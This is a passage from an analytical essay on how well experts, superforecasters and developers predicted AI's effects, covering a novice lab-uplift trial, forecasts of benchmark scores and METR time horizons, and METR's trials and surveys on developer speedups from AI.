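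Another result is clearer evidence of a real difference. Parry and colleagues ranked all 77 people by accuracy on 12 questions that could already be scored. The top 15 included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of a top 15 without any virologists would be only about 1.5%. However, Parry and colleagues say the cutoff of 15 was arbitrary, and striking patterns are easy to find by looking for them after seeing the data.

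Even if the virologists really did forecast worse, their knowledge of virology may not be the cause. The superforecasters knew less about laboratories, but they also had a record of accurate forecasting. People with that record may start by asking how often untrained people finish any difficult eight-week project on their own, which would produce a low forecast regardless of what they knew about cells. Hinds could vary people's expertise herself, but nobody can randomly assign people to a career in virology. A survey of virologists who also have good forecasting records would help, if enough of them exist.

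The curse of knowledge could plausibly explain why the virologists misjudged beginners, but so could ordinary inexperience at forecasting, and the trial's results fit both explanations. Either way, a virologist's estimate of how many untrained people will succeed in a laboratory needs checking against a measured rate.

### Errors about beginners and errors about AI

A forecast for the AI group combines a guess about beginners' ability with a guess about how much AI will help them. The internet-only group makes it possible to separate the two.

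The median virologist's forecast for the AI group was about 35 percentage points too high (40% against an actual 5.2%). About 23 of those points came from overestimating how beginners would do with only the internet, and the other 11 or so from overestimating the effect of AI. The median superforecaster's forecast was about 11 points too high, with only one or two points coming from misjudging beginners. The two groups were therefore about equally wrong about the effect of AI in percentage points, and the virologists' larger error came mostly from overestimating beginners without AI.

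The biosecurity experts probably expected the most from AI. When Parry and colleagues combined the biosecurity experts' forecasts with the virologists', the medians were 20% without AI and 40% with it. That 20-point gain is twice what the virologists alone expected. People who work on biosecurity may have paid more attention to warnings about AI or to its rapid progress on written tests.

The forecasts look better when expressed as the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. The virologists' medians imply a ratio of 1.3, the superforecasters' 2, and the whole panel's about 2.3. Hong and colleagues' pooled model gives a ratio of 1.32 for the three core tasks, and its interval of 0.69 to 2.35 contains all three forecasts. The virologists were the least accurate on the success rates but may have been the most accurate about how much AI multiplies them, although these ratios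 of group medians may differ from the ratio a typical individual had in mind.

The trial was also too small to reliably detect the uplift that superforecasters predicted. Their medians imply slightly more than a doubling of the odds of success, and Hong and colleagues calculate that, given how few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. The trial is strong evidence that forecasters overestimated how many beginners would succeed with AI, but much weaker evidence that they overestimated the proportional uplift.

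The forecasters may also have been right that the beginners lacked good advice but wrong that AI would supply it. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the AI group's transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the cloning task. Before starting lab work, participants had to settle on a plan, which they could do entirely on a computer. Active Site's records suggested that 56 of the 77 had got this step right. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded.

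Among people with a workable plan, 41% succeeded at the bench, compared with 21% in the original count. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore a smaller obstacle than it had seemed, and bad advice was a larger one. A virologist who asked a chatbot the same question would notice many of the bad answers, but Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners can't. This could be another reason experts misjudge beginners, since an expert who finds the advice useful may assume that a beginner will too.

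### How forecasts moved after the result

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told their 77 forecasters the trial's result, showed them one another's forecasts and surveyed them again. Of the 77, 65 responded, and most lowered their forecasts of how an AI group would do in a future trial. The median forecaster now expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% if it did so in 2030. In the first survey, the median forecast for mid-2025 models had been 27%.

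The forecasters also agreed more closely. The middle half gave between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, a much narrower range than the trial's own uncertainty. With four successes out of 77, the true rate for the 2025 models could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 13%, so repeating the trial unchanged could easily give a result outside the forecasters' range. Some of the agreement may come from copying, because the forecasters saw each other's numbers at the same time as the result.

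The 7% figure may be too low. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled the 2025 participants, and that they cope better with badly written questions. One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, adds that people may take time to learn to use AI well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But Hong and colleagues found that participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did no better, at least in cell culture.

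Nobody appears to have published a repeat by early December 2026, so the forecast for 2026 cannot be scored yet. METR's author called for trials of this kind about twice a year, and Active Site said it would repeat its own. In November, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. Forecasters of a repeat will have a measured success rate for beginners without AI, which the METR author says was a major point of disagreement before the first trial. They will then only need to predict how much the new models add, which even the superforecasters got wrong.

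The result changed forecasts of epidemics much less. The forecasters had estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. After learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median among those who answered both surveys fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median estimate rose to 0.7% when forecasters were asked to suppose that a later trial found success rates of 5% without AI and 25% with it.

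Experts' answers to "what if" questions may be poor predictions of how they will react when the event happens. In the earlier survey, the median expert put the risk of an outbreak at 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. By the time Parry and colleagues ran their first survey, o3 had done that, yet the median in their panel was still 0.3%, under a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. The panels were different, so this doesn't show that any expert mispredicted their own reaction. But if the first panel's answers had been a good guide to expert opinion, the second panel's estimate should have been several times higher.

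### Large gains on computer-based tasks

Beginners gained much more from AI on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with LLMs beat those experts on three.

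The 4.16 multiple is relative to a low baseline. The newsletter post *Novice Uplift?*, a critical reading of the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without AI and 17% with it, meaning most answers were wrong even with AI. Those rounded figures give a ratio of about 3.4, so the 4.16 presumably comes from a different way of combining the tests.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models alone often did better than novices using them. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, slightly above the experts' 22%, while the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own, according to the Hindustan Times article. A forecaster who correctly predicted a model's score could still have overestimated the score of a novice using it by a factor of two.

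If forecasters had known the 4.16 multiple and the internet-only success rate of 6.6%, they could have multiplied the two to predict 27% for the AI group. That is the same as the whole panel's median forecast and about five times the actual result. Even a good measurement of uplift on computer-based biology tasks would have been a poor baseline forecast for the laboratory.

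## Forecasts of AI benchmark scores made in 2022 and around the start of 2025

Forecasters of the laboratory trial had almost no earlier results to work from. Benchmark forecasters have more, because developers publish scores for each new model. Organisers have compared two large sets of benchmark forecasts with the actual results. The forecasts from 2022 badly underestimated AI scores, while those from around the start of 2025 were roughly right.

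### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants worked through four stages over four months, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

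By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how the forecasters did. Four of the questions were about well-known tests of AI. Three of these were about MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

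| Outcome | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the Olympiad, the superforecasters' squared error was (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 and the experts' was (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835. The errors look similar even though the experts gave the event nearly four times the probability, because the Brier score changes little between two very low forecasts.

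If the four results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But they aren't independent, since faster progress in AI raises all four scores at once. If they were perfectly linked, the chance of all four would equal the lowest single probability, which is about 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The right figure for each group is somewhere between these extremes, so the experts may have been unlucky as well as biased. The Olympiad question also has the early-checking problem that affected the biologists' forecasts, because the date of the first gold was known by 2025 only because it came so soon.

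Earlier contests make bad luck a less plausible explanation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran in mid-2021. In that contest, professional forecasters underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. Forecasters underestimated progress again in his follow-up contest for 2023.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Across all scored questions, experts forecasting in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

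The experts forecast AI more accurately than the superforecasters did, but they did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which happened to help them only on AI. Raising every forecast of technological progress would have improved the AI forecasts but made the green technology forecasts worse.

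Members of the educated public did far worse than either group, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, equivalent to falling from the 50th percentile to the 3rd. Some of this gap may come from effort, since the participants had four months to research and argue about their forecasts. The gap is still good evidence against the claim that novices forecast better than experts, at least on questions about technology and world events. Hinds's experts did poorly on a different problem, predicting how long beginners would take.

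Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was also almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks, so organisers can't use these scores to decide whose estimate of the risk from AI in 2100 to believe.

### Simple rules and the median forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants with two baseline forecasts, "no change" and "the trend continues". Individual forecasters failed to beat either. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

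Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individual forecasts. If scores follow a bell curve, that is like moving from the 50th percentile to the 84th. The median works because individual errors partly cancel out and a few extreme answers barely affect it. Organisers can also use it with experts who have no forecasting track record.

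The institute found weak evidence that the median forecast beat a forecast of no change, and no evidence that it beat the trend. The trend rule did well for a method that takes a few minutes to apply.

Like an average, though, a median does not remove bias that forecasters share. The gain of one standard deviation is an average over questions on many subjects, and the AI questions were the ones where most people were wrong in the same direction.

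### The AI 2025 survey

Around the end of 2024, the newsletter AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress over the coming year. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, counts 421 respondents, most of whom heard about the survey through the newsletter or social media. About three quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years of it or less. Many had no record as forecasters. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030.

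Half of the survey was about FrontierMath and four other benchmarks. RE-Bench measures performance on open-ended machine learning problems, where a score of 1 is the level of human experts. SWE-bench Verified uses real software problems, Cybench uses tasks from cybersecurity competitions, and OSWorld tests simple computer tasks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that raised three of the starting scores.

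| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Score after o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

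The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, it missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change from the scores after o3 would have missed by 30. Individuals couldn't beat the "no change" rule in the 2022 tournament, but it would have done badly here because AI scores change quickly.

About a third of respondents also gave 80% intervals, and 81% of these contained the outcome across the five benchmarks. This is limited evidence of calibration, because the hundreds of intervals were for only five outcomes, and people who chose to give an interval may be more careful than the rest. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis, and may not have recalculated the share of OSWorld intervals that contained it.

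The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly a coincidence. Epoch AI notes that the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who forecast before o3 and about 10% above it among those who forecast afterwards. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 people in the first group and 275 in the second. The first group had reacted too little to earlier progress and the second slightly too much to o3, so pooling their forecasts cancelled most of both errors.

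### Measuring progress in log-odds

Percentage points are a poor measure of progress on a benchmark. Going from 50% to 60% means solving a fifth of the remaining problems, while going from 85% to 95% means solving two thirds of them. Forecasters therefore often use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share solved divided by the share not solved:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. If the curve is logistic, the most common kind of S-curve, the log-odds of the score form a straight line, which is easy to extend.

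On Cybench, the starting score was 35% (log-odds of −0.62), the forecast was 62% (0.49) and the outcome was 82% (1.52). Forecasters expected the log-odds to rise by 1.11 and they rose by 2.14, so forecasters expected about half the progress that occurred. On OSWorld, the expected rise was 1.53 and the actual rise was 2.10, so forecasters expected about three quarters of the progress. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters who started from o3's score expected about twice the progress that occurred.

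Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts and suggests two reasons for the miss. Some respondents argued that the tasks were hard without extrapolating from the benchmark's past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks. The sample is small, but a baseline forecast can fix the first kind of error.

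### How to extrapolate a trend

Someone who argues from the difficulty of Cybench's tasks is taking what psychologists call the inside view, reasoning from the details of the case. The outside view starts from what happened in similar cases, such as earlier scores on the same benchmark or how scores on other benchmarks have usually changed. To use it to reduce bias, experts write down the baseline forecast first and move away from it only for a stated reason. They don't need feedback on their own past forecasts, but they do need a series of earlier measurements. In 2022 there was no such series for Olympiad medals, because AI had not yet won any.

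Forecasters first have to choose a series of scores, and they often make mistakes at this stage. After OpenAI announced o3, the organisers updated the SWE-bench Verified starting score from 55% to 71.7%, but some respondents still reasoned from the old figure. The FrontierMath starting score of 24% came from OpenAI's own test of o3, while the outcome came from Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored no more than 18.7%. A series can also change while people are forecasting it, as when OSWorld's makers replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025.

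Forecasts also depend on the scale used to extrapolate. In the weeks around the survey, o3 raised the best SWE-bench Verified score by 16.7 percentage points. Another jump of that size would give 88.4%, almost exactly the median forecast, and a third would give an impossible 105%. In log-odds, a second equal jump would give 84%, closer to the actual score of 80.9%, and further jumps could never take the score past 100%.

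Forecasters also need to know the highest achievable score. Epoch AI estimates that 5–10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are faulty, so the highest realistic score is between 90% and 95%. Only 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model it tested, slightly below the median forecast of 88%. Some respondents had argued that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve, which is true but doesn't help much in forecasting the last few percentage points. On RE-Bench, some people forecast scores above 1.82, the theoretical maximum implied by the seven tasks.

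Finally, a trend can speed up. The survey's worst miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, where the median forecast was $16 billion and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the miss came from an outdated starting figure. Respondents saw $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure shown, and 3.4 times the correct one would have been about $22 billion. The rest of the miss came from faster growth than expected. Many respondents assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew to 4.8 times its starting level.

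The same forecasters overestimated public concern about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. Extrapolating the past trend would have been more accurate. The respondents who forecast 5% or more expected job losses and safety worries to change public opinion quickly.

### Why the 2025 forecasts were better

The 2025 forecasters were predicting only a year ahead, while the 2022 forecasts for the Olympiad covered almost three years. Errors in the expected rate of progress accumulate. If someone expects half the true rate, their error in log-odds will be three times as large after three years as after one.

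Respondents in 2025 also saw the current scores next to the questions, so they didn't have to guess how well AI already performed. However, the 2022 participants had months to look up current scores, and the revenue forecasts were far too low even though respondents saw a starting value.

The third difference is who took part. The 2025 respondents had chosen to answer a survey in an AI newsletter, and many probably knew the benchmarks well. Their belief in fast progress may also have made them more accurate. Yet within the survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected them later. This comparison is limited because even the later group was optimistic by most experts' standards, and 90% of all respondents expected human-level machines by 2040. Staff of the AI Futures Project, known for its forecasts of rapid progress,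 did well overall but lost accuracy mainly by overestimating scores on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel helps to separate these explanations because its members are senior experts who also make short-range forecasts. In late 2025, they forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

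A reader commenting on that post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems. The best models had each solved one, so a forecast of 14% meant about one more. GPT-5.2 solved five, but earlier models had together solved three, so it added only two new ones. With so few problems, a lucky run can look like years of progress. Even so, the panel's forecast was much too low about a year ahead, so a short horizon doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

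The best explanation is probably a mix of the short horizon, respondents' familiarity with the benchmarks and some luck, including errors that cancelled out on FrontierMath. Organisers could test how much each matters by randomly assigning experts to see the past scores or not, and to forecast one year ahead or three. Without such an experiment, the 2025 survey is weak evidence that showing people the current score removes their bias.

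### Forecasting task length in 2026

In spring 2026 the panel forecast a measure that is meant to avoid the ceiling of an ordinary benchmark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve showing how an AI system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. A 50% time horizon of two hours means that the system has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, however long the system itself takes.

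In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours.

A baseline forecast would extend METR's past growth, but the answer depends on which years the forecaster uses. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year since. These rates are mostly for 50% horizons, but METR has found that the 80% trend is very similar. Applied to the 255 days from 20 April to the end of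 the year, they give very different results:

| Assumed growth | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Threefold a year (before 2024) | 3.2 hours |
| Doubling every 210 days (long run) | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 135 days (2025) | 5.6 hours |
| Tenfold a year (since 2024) | 7.5 hours |

The panel's medians match the long-run trend almost exactly. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. This was already above the public's forecast, and a further rise of more than about 10% in the remaining seven-plus months would make the experts' forecast too low as well.

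In January 2026, when the best model's 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised this because recent growth might be faster (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and she concluded that even her adjusted forecast was much too conservative.

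Greenblatt had made the opposite mistake a year earlier. He had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. A forecaster could not have known from the earlier measurements that it was right to follow the trend in 2025 but a mistake to follow it too closely in 2026.

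One possible reason 2026 was different is that AI progress sped up. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's team had not expected this. The acceleration is clear only when METR includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Outside forecasters who extrapolate from public models may therefore learn about a change in the trend months after it happens.

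### Where the measure stands now

METR warned in May that its task suite can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, because models now complete nearly all the tasks. The uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that few tasks in the suite are beyond the latest models, and only 5 of the suite's 31 longest tasks have measured human times. Technical choices matter more as models complete more of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

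A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people may not always mean the same increase in difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the rapid growth in time horizons while models were moving through the easier range may be due to the tasks rather than to faster progress in the models, so extending a straight line through those years is a doubtful way to forecast later ones.

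In METR's assessment of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added to its suite much longer tasks and some that require judgment, on which models did worse. AI systems also designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful. The score for the panel's question may depend on whether the institute uses the old suite or the new one.

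That month Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, put the top of METR's older 80% chart at about four hours, again for Mythos Preview. This is longer than the institute's figure of 3 hours 6 minutes and would mean all three median forecasts were too low. For the strongest current models he uses an estimate of about nine hours, based on their scores on other benchmarks. If that is right, AI has already passed the eight-hour mark that the panel's median expert expected by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. But the estimate is an extrapolation, and METR hasn't measured it.

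Naam's main argument is that these hours are a poor guide to ordinary work. Internal data suggest that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Some of the difference is expected, because METR's testers come to each task without context, and an expert who already knows a project might finish the same work up to ten times faster. But Naam's benchmark-based figure for OpenAI is 33 times the figure from real tasks, so even a tenfold adjustment leaves a gap of about threefold. A forecaster could predict METR's chart perfectly and still be badly wrong about how much work a model can take over.

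## Software developers estimating how much AI speeds them up

Unlike the biologists and the benchmark forecasters, software developers can try an AI system on their own work before estimating how much it helps. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, this experience barely changed their forecasts.

### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

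Each developer listed real tasks from the project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. METR then randomly decided, usually by a simulated coin flip, whether the developer could use AI on that task. Of the 246 tasks, 136 allowed AI and 110 didn't. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported how long they worked on each task, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

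Becker and colleagues estimated the effect of AI with a regression:

log(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

The variable AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The forecast adjusts for the difficulty of the task, and e^β − 1 is the proportional change in time due to AI. In a simple comparison of averages, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but the AI group happened to have slightly harder tasks. After the adjustment, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

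| | Change in time due to AI | Minutes for a task that takes 100 without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% | 80 |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 |

### The outside experts

The 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts made less accurate forecasts than the developers, even though they received a detailed description of the study and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate answer. No machine-learning expert predicted a slowdown. A forecast of "no change" would have been off by 19 percentage points, about a third of the experts' average error.

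The experts had some reason for optimism. Earlier trials had found that AI helped people finish coding tasks 21% to 56% faster, so someone who took the outside view would also have predicted a large speedup. But those trials used artificial tasks, such as writing a very basic web server, while the METR developers were improving code they already knew well. The outside view failed here because the earlier cases were too different from the new one. All 88 experts were forecasting the same result, so their forecasts are only one test of expert judgment.

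### Why experience didn't correct the developers

By the end of the study, the developers had worked an average of about 30 hours each, a little over half of that on tasks that allowed AI. Their estimate of the time AI saved them had fallen only slightly, from 24% to 20%.

The developers were fairly good at judging time in general. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also reported their working time accurately. For the tasks with usable screen recordings, METR found a slowdown of 25% from the recordings and 24% from the developers' own reports.

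On tasks where the developers predicted that AI would save them a third or more of their time, it didn't slow them down, and the slowdown was larger where they predicted smaller savings. These comparisons rest on few tasks, but they suggest that the developers had fair resolution and poor calibration, meaning they could tell which tasks suited AI better but overestimated the savings overall.

The likely reason is that a developer does each task only once. Someone who finishes a task with AI in 119 minutes never sees that it would have taken 100 minutes without AI, so they have to guess that time to judge the saving. If they believe AI saved 20%, they are guessing about 149 minutes, which is about 50% too long.

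Developers may judge how much time AI saved them by how hard the work felt, which is an unreliable guide to time. One developer said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. Time spent reviewing the AI's code or waiting for it may feel shorter than time spent writing code, though the trial didn't test this. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, so they presumably got something from it besides speed. People also tend to remember practised tasks as shorter than they were, which may add to the error.

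A larger survey also shows that people can like a tool without thinking it saves them much time. *Beyond the Commit* (2026) reports answers from 2,898 engineers about GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. While 86% were satisfied with it, about 60% reported saving less than an hour. Nearly 400 were very satisfied but reported saving only about 30 minutes a week.

Developers learn from experience how long a task took and how it felt. Measured feedback compares their forecast with what happened, and for a forecast of AI's effect, that comparison requires data on how long similar tasks take without AI. The developers got plenty of feedback on task length, which they forecast fairly well, but almost none on AI's effect.

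The developers had recorded their times for tasks with and without AI, but each developer had only about 15 tasks. If one developer's times vary as much as the whole group's, the 95% interval from 15 tasks would run from about a third less time with AI to more than twice as much. No developer could have reliably spotted a 19% slowdown from their own records.

Developers can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares METR's trial with an earlier one, in which freelance developers did a short, self-contained programming task. Developers using Copilot finished 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. Subtracting 40 percentage points from every developer's estimate would have roughly corrected the error in METR's trial but made the Copilot estimates much less accurate.

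### A slowdown from early 2025

The 19% slowdown applies to experts using early-2025 AI tools on code they knew well. Most of the tasks date from February and March 2025. Becker and colleagues noted that more reliable models might speed up the same developers, and that the tools available then might already help people on smaller or less familiar projects.

In a post about how it presented the trial, METR says it considered leading with the developers' overestimate rather than the slowdown, because the evidence for the overestimate was stronger and it seemed more likely to hold in other settings. Even the most favourable end of the interval, a 2% slowdown, is 22 points from the 20% saving that developers believed they had made.

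METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February (METR, 2026). The trial included 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had been in the first trial, AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18%, but the interval ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

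METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Some didn't finish the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Pay had also fallen to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

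This kind of selection can hide a large gain. Suppose AI halves the time a developer spends on a third of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest. If the developer keeps that third out of the trial, the trial will measure no effect.

The argument assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI helps with, even though they misjudged its average effect. The first trial offers some support for this, since the slowdown was smallest where developers expected the most help. METR therefore thinks the true savings were probably larger than it measured, but can't say by how much. METR's time measurements were also less reliable, because some developers worked on something else while an AI agent did the task.

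Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI now helps considerably. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of METR's researchers. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

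### METR's 2026 survey

Trials like these have become harder to run, so METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, between February and April 2026, and published the results in May. METR asked about speed and value separately, because someone might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of days, even though the dashboard hardly matters to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times the value without AI.

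Respondents also looked back at March 2025 and estimated their gain in value at that time at 1.3 times. The developers in the first trial believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, which is equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast. A different group of people, asked a year later, therefore gave a similar estimate, although METR's measurements from the same months showed a slowdown. The match is only suggestive, since the respondents did different work and may really have gained.

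METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any subgroup. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about the earlier gap between developers' estimates and the measured results, and lowered their answers accordingly. If so, learning about other people's errors may help people correct their own, which would be encouraging because organisers could easily tell forecasters about past errors.

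But METR lists other explanations. Its staff may have reacted too strongly to the earlier result, may do work that AI helps with less, or may be less free to switch to tasks where AI helps a lot. People who knew METR's staff were also much more likely to respond than strangers. Only about 2% of strangers answered METR's emails, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

METR didn't measure how much anyone in the survey gained. If AI doubled the value of everyone's work, the staff with the lowest estimates would have been the least accurate. A better test would be to tell a random half of respondents about the 2025 gap before asking everyone for estimates, then measure both halves' gains.

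The highest estimates appear to have been too high. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

Staff estimates also inform judgments about AI risk. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used a small staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed, based on other evidence, but thought the survey added little, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

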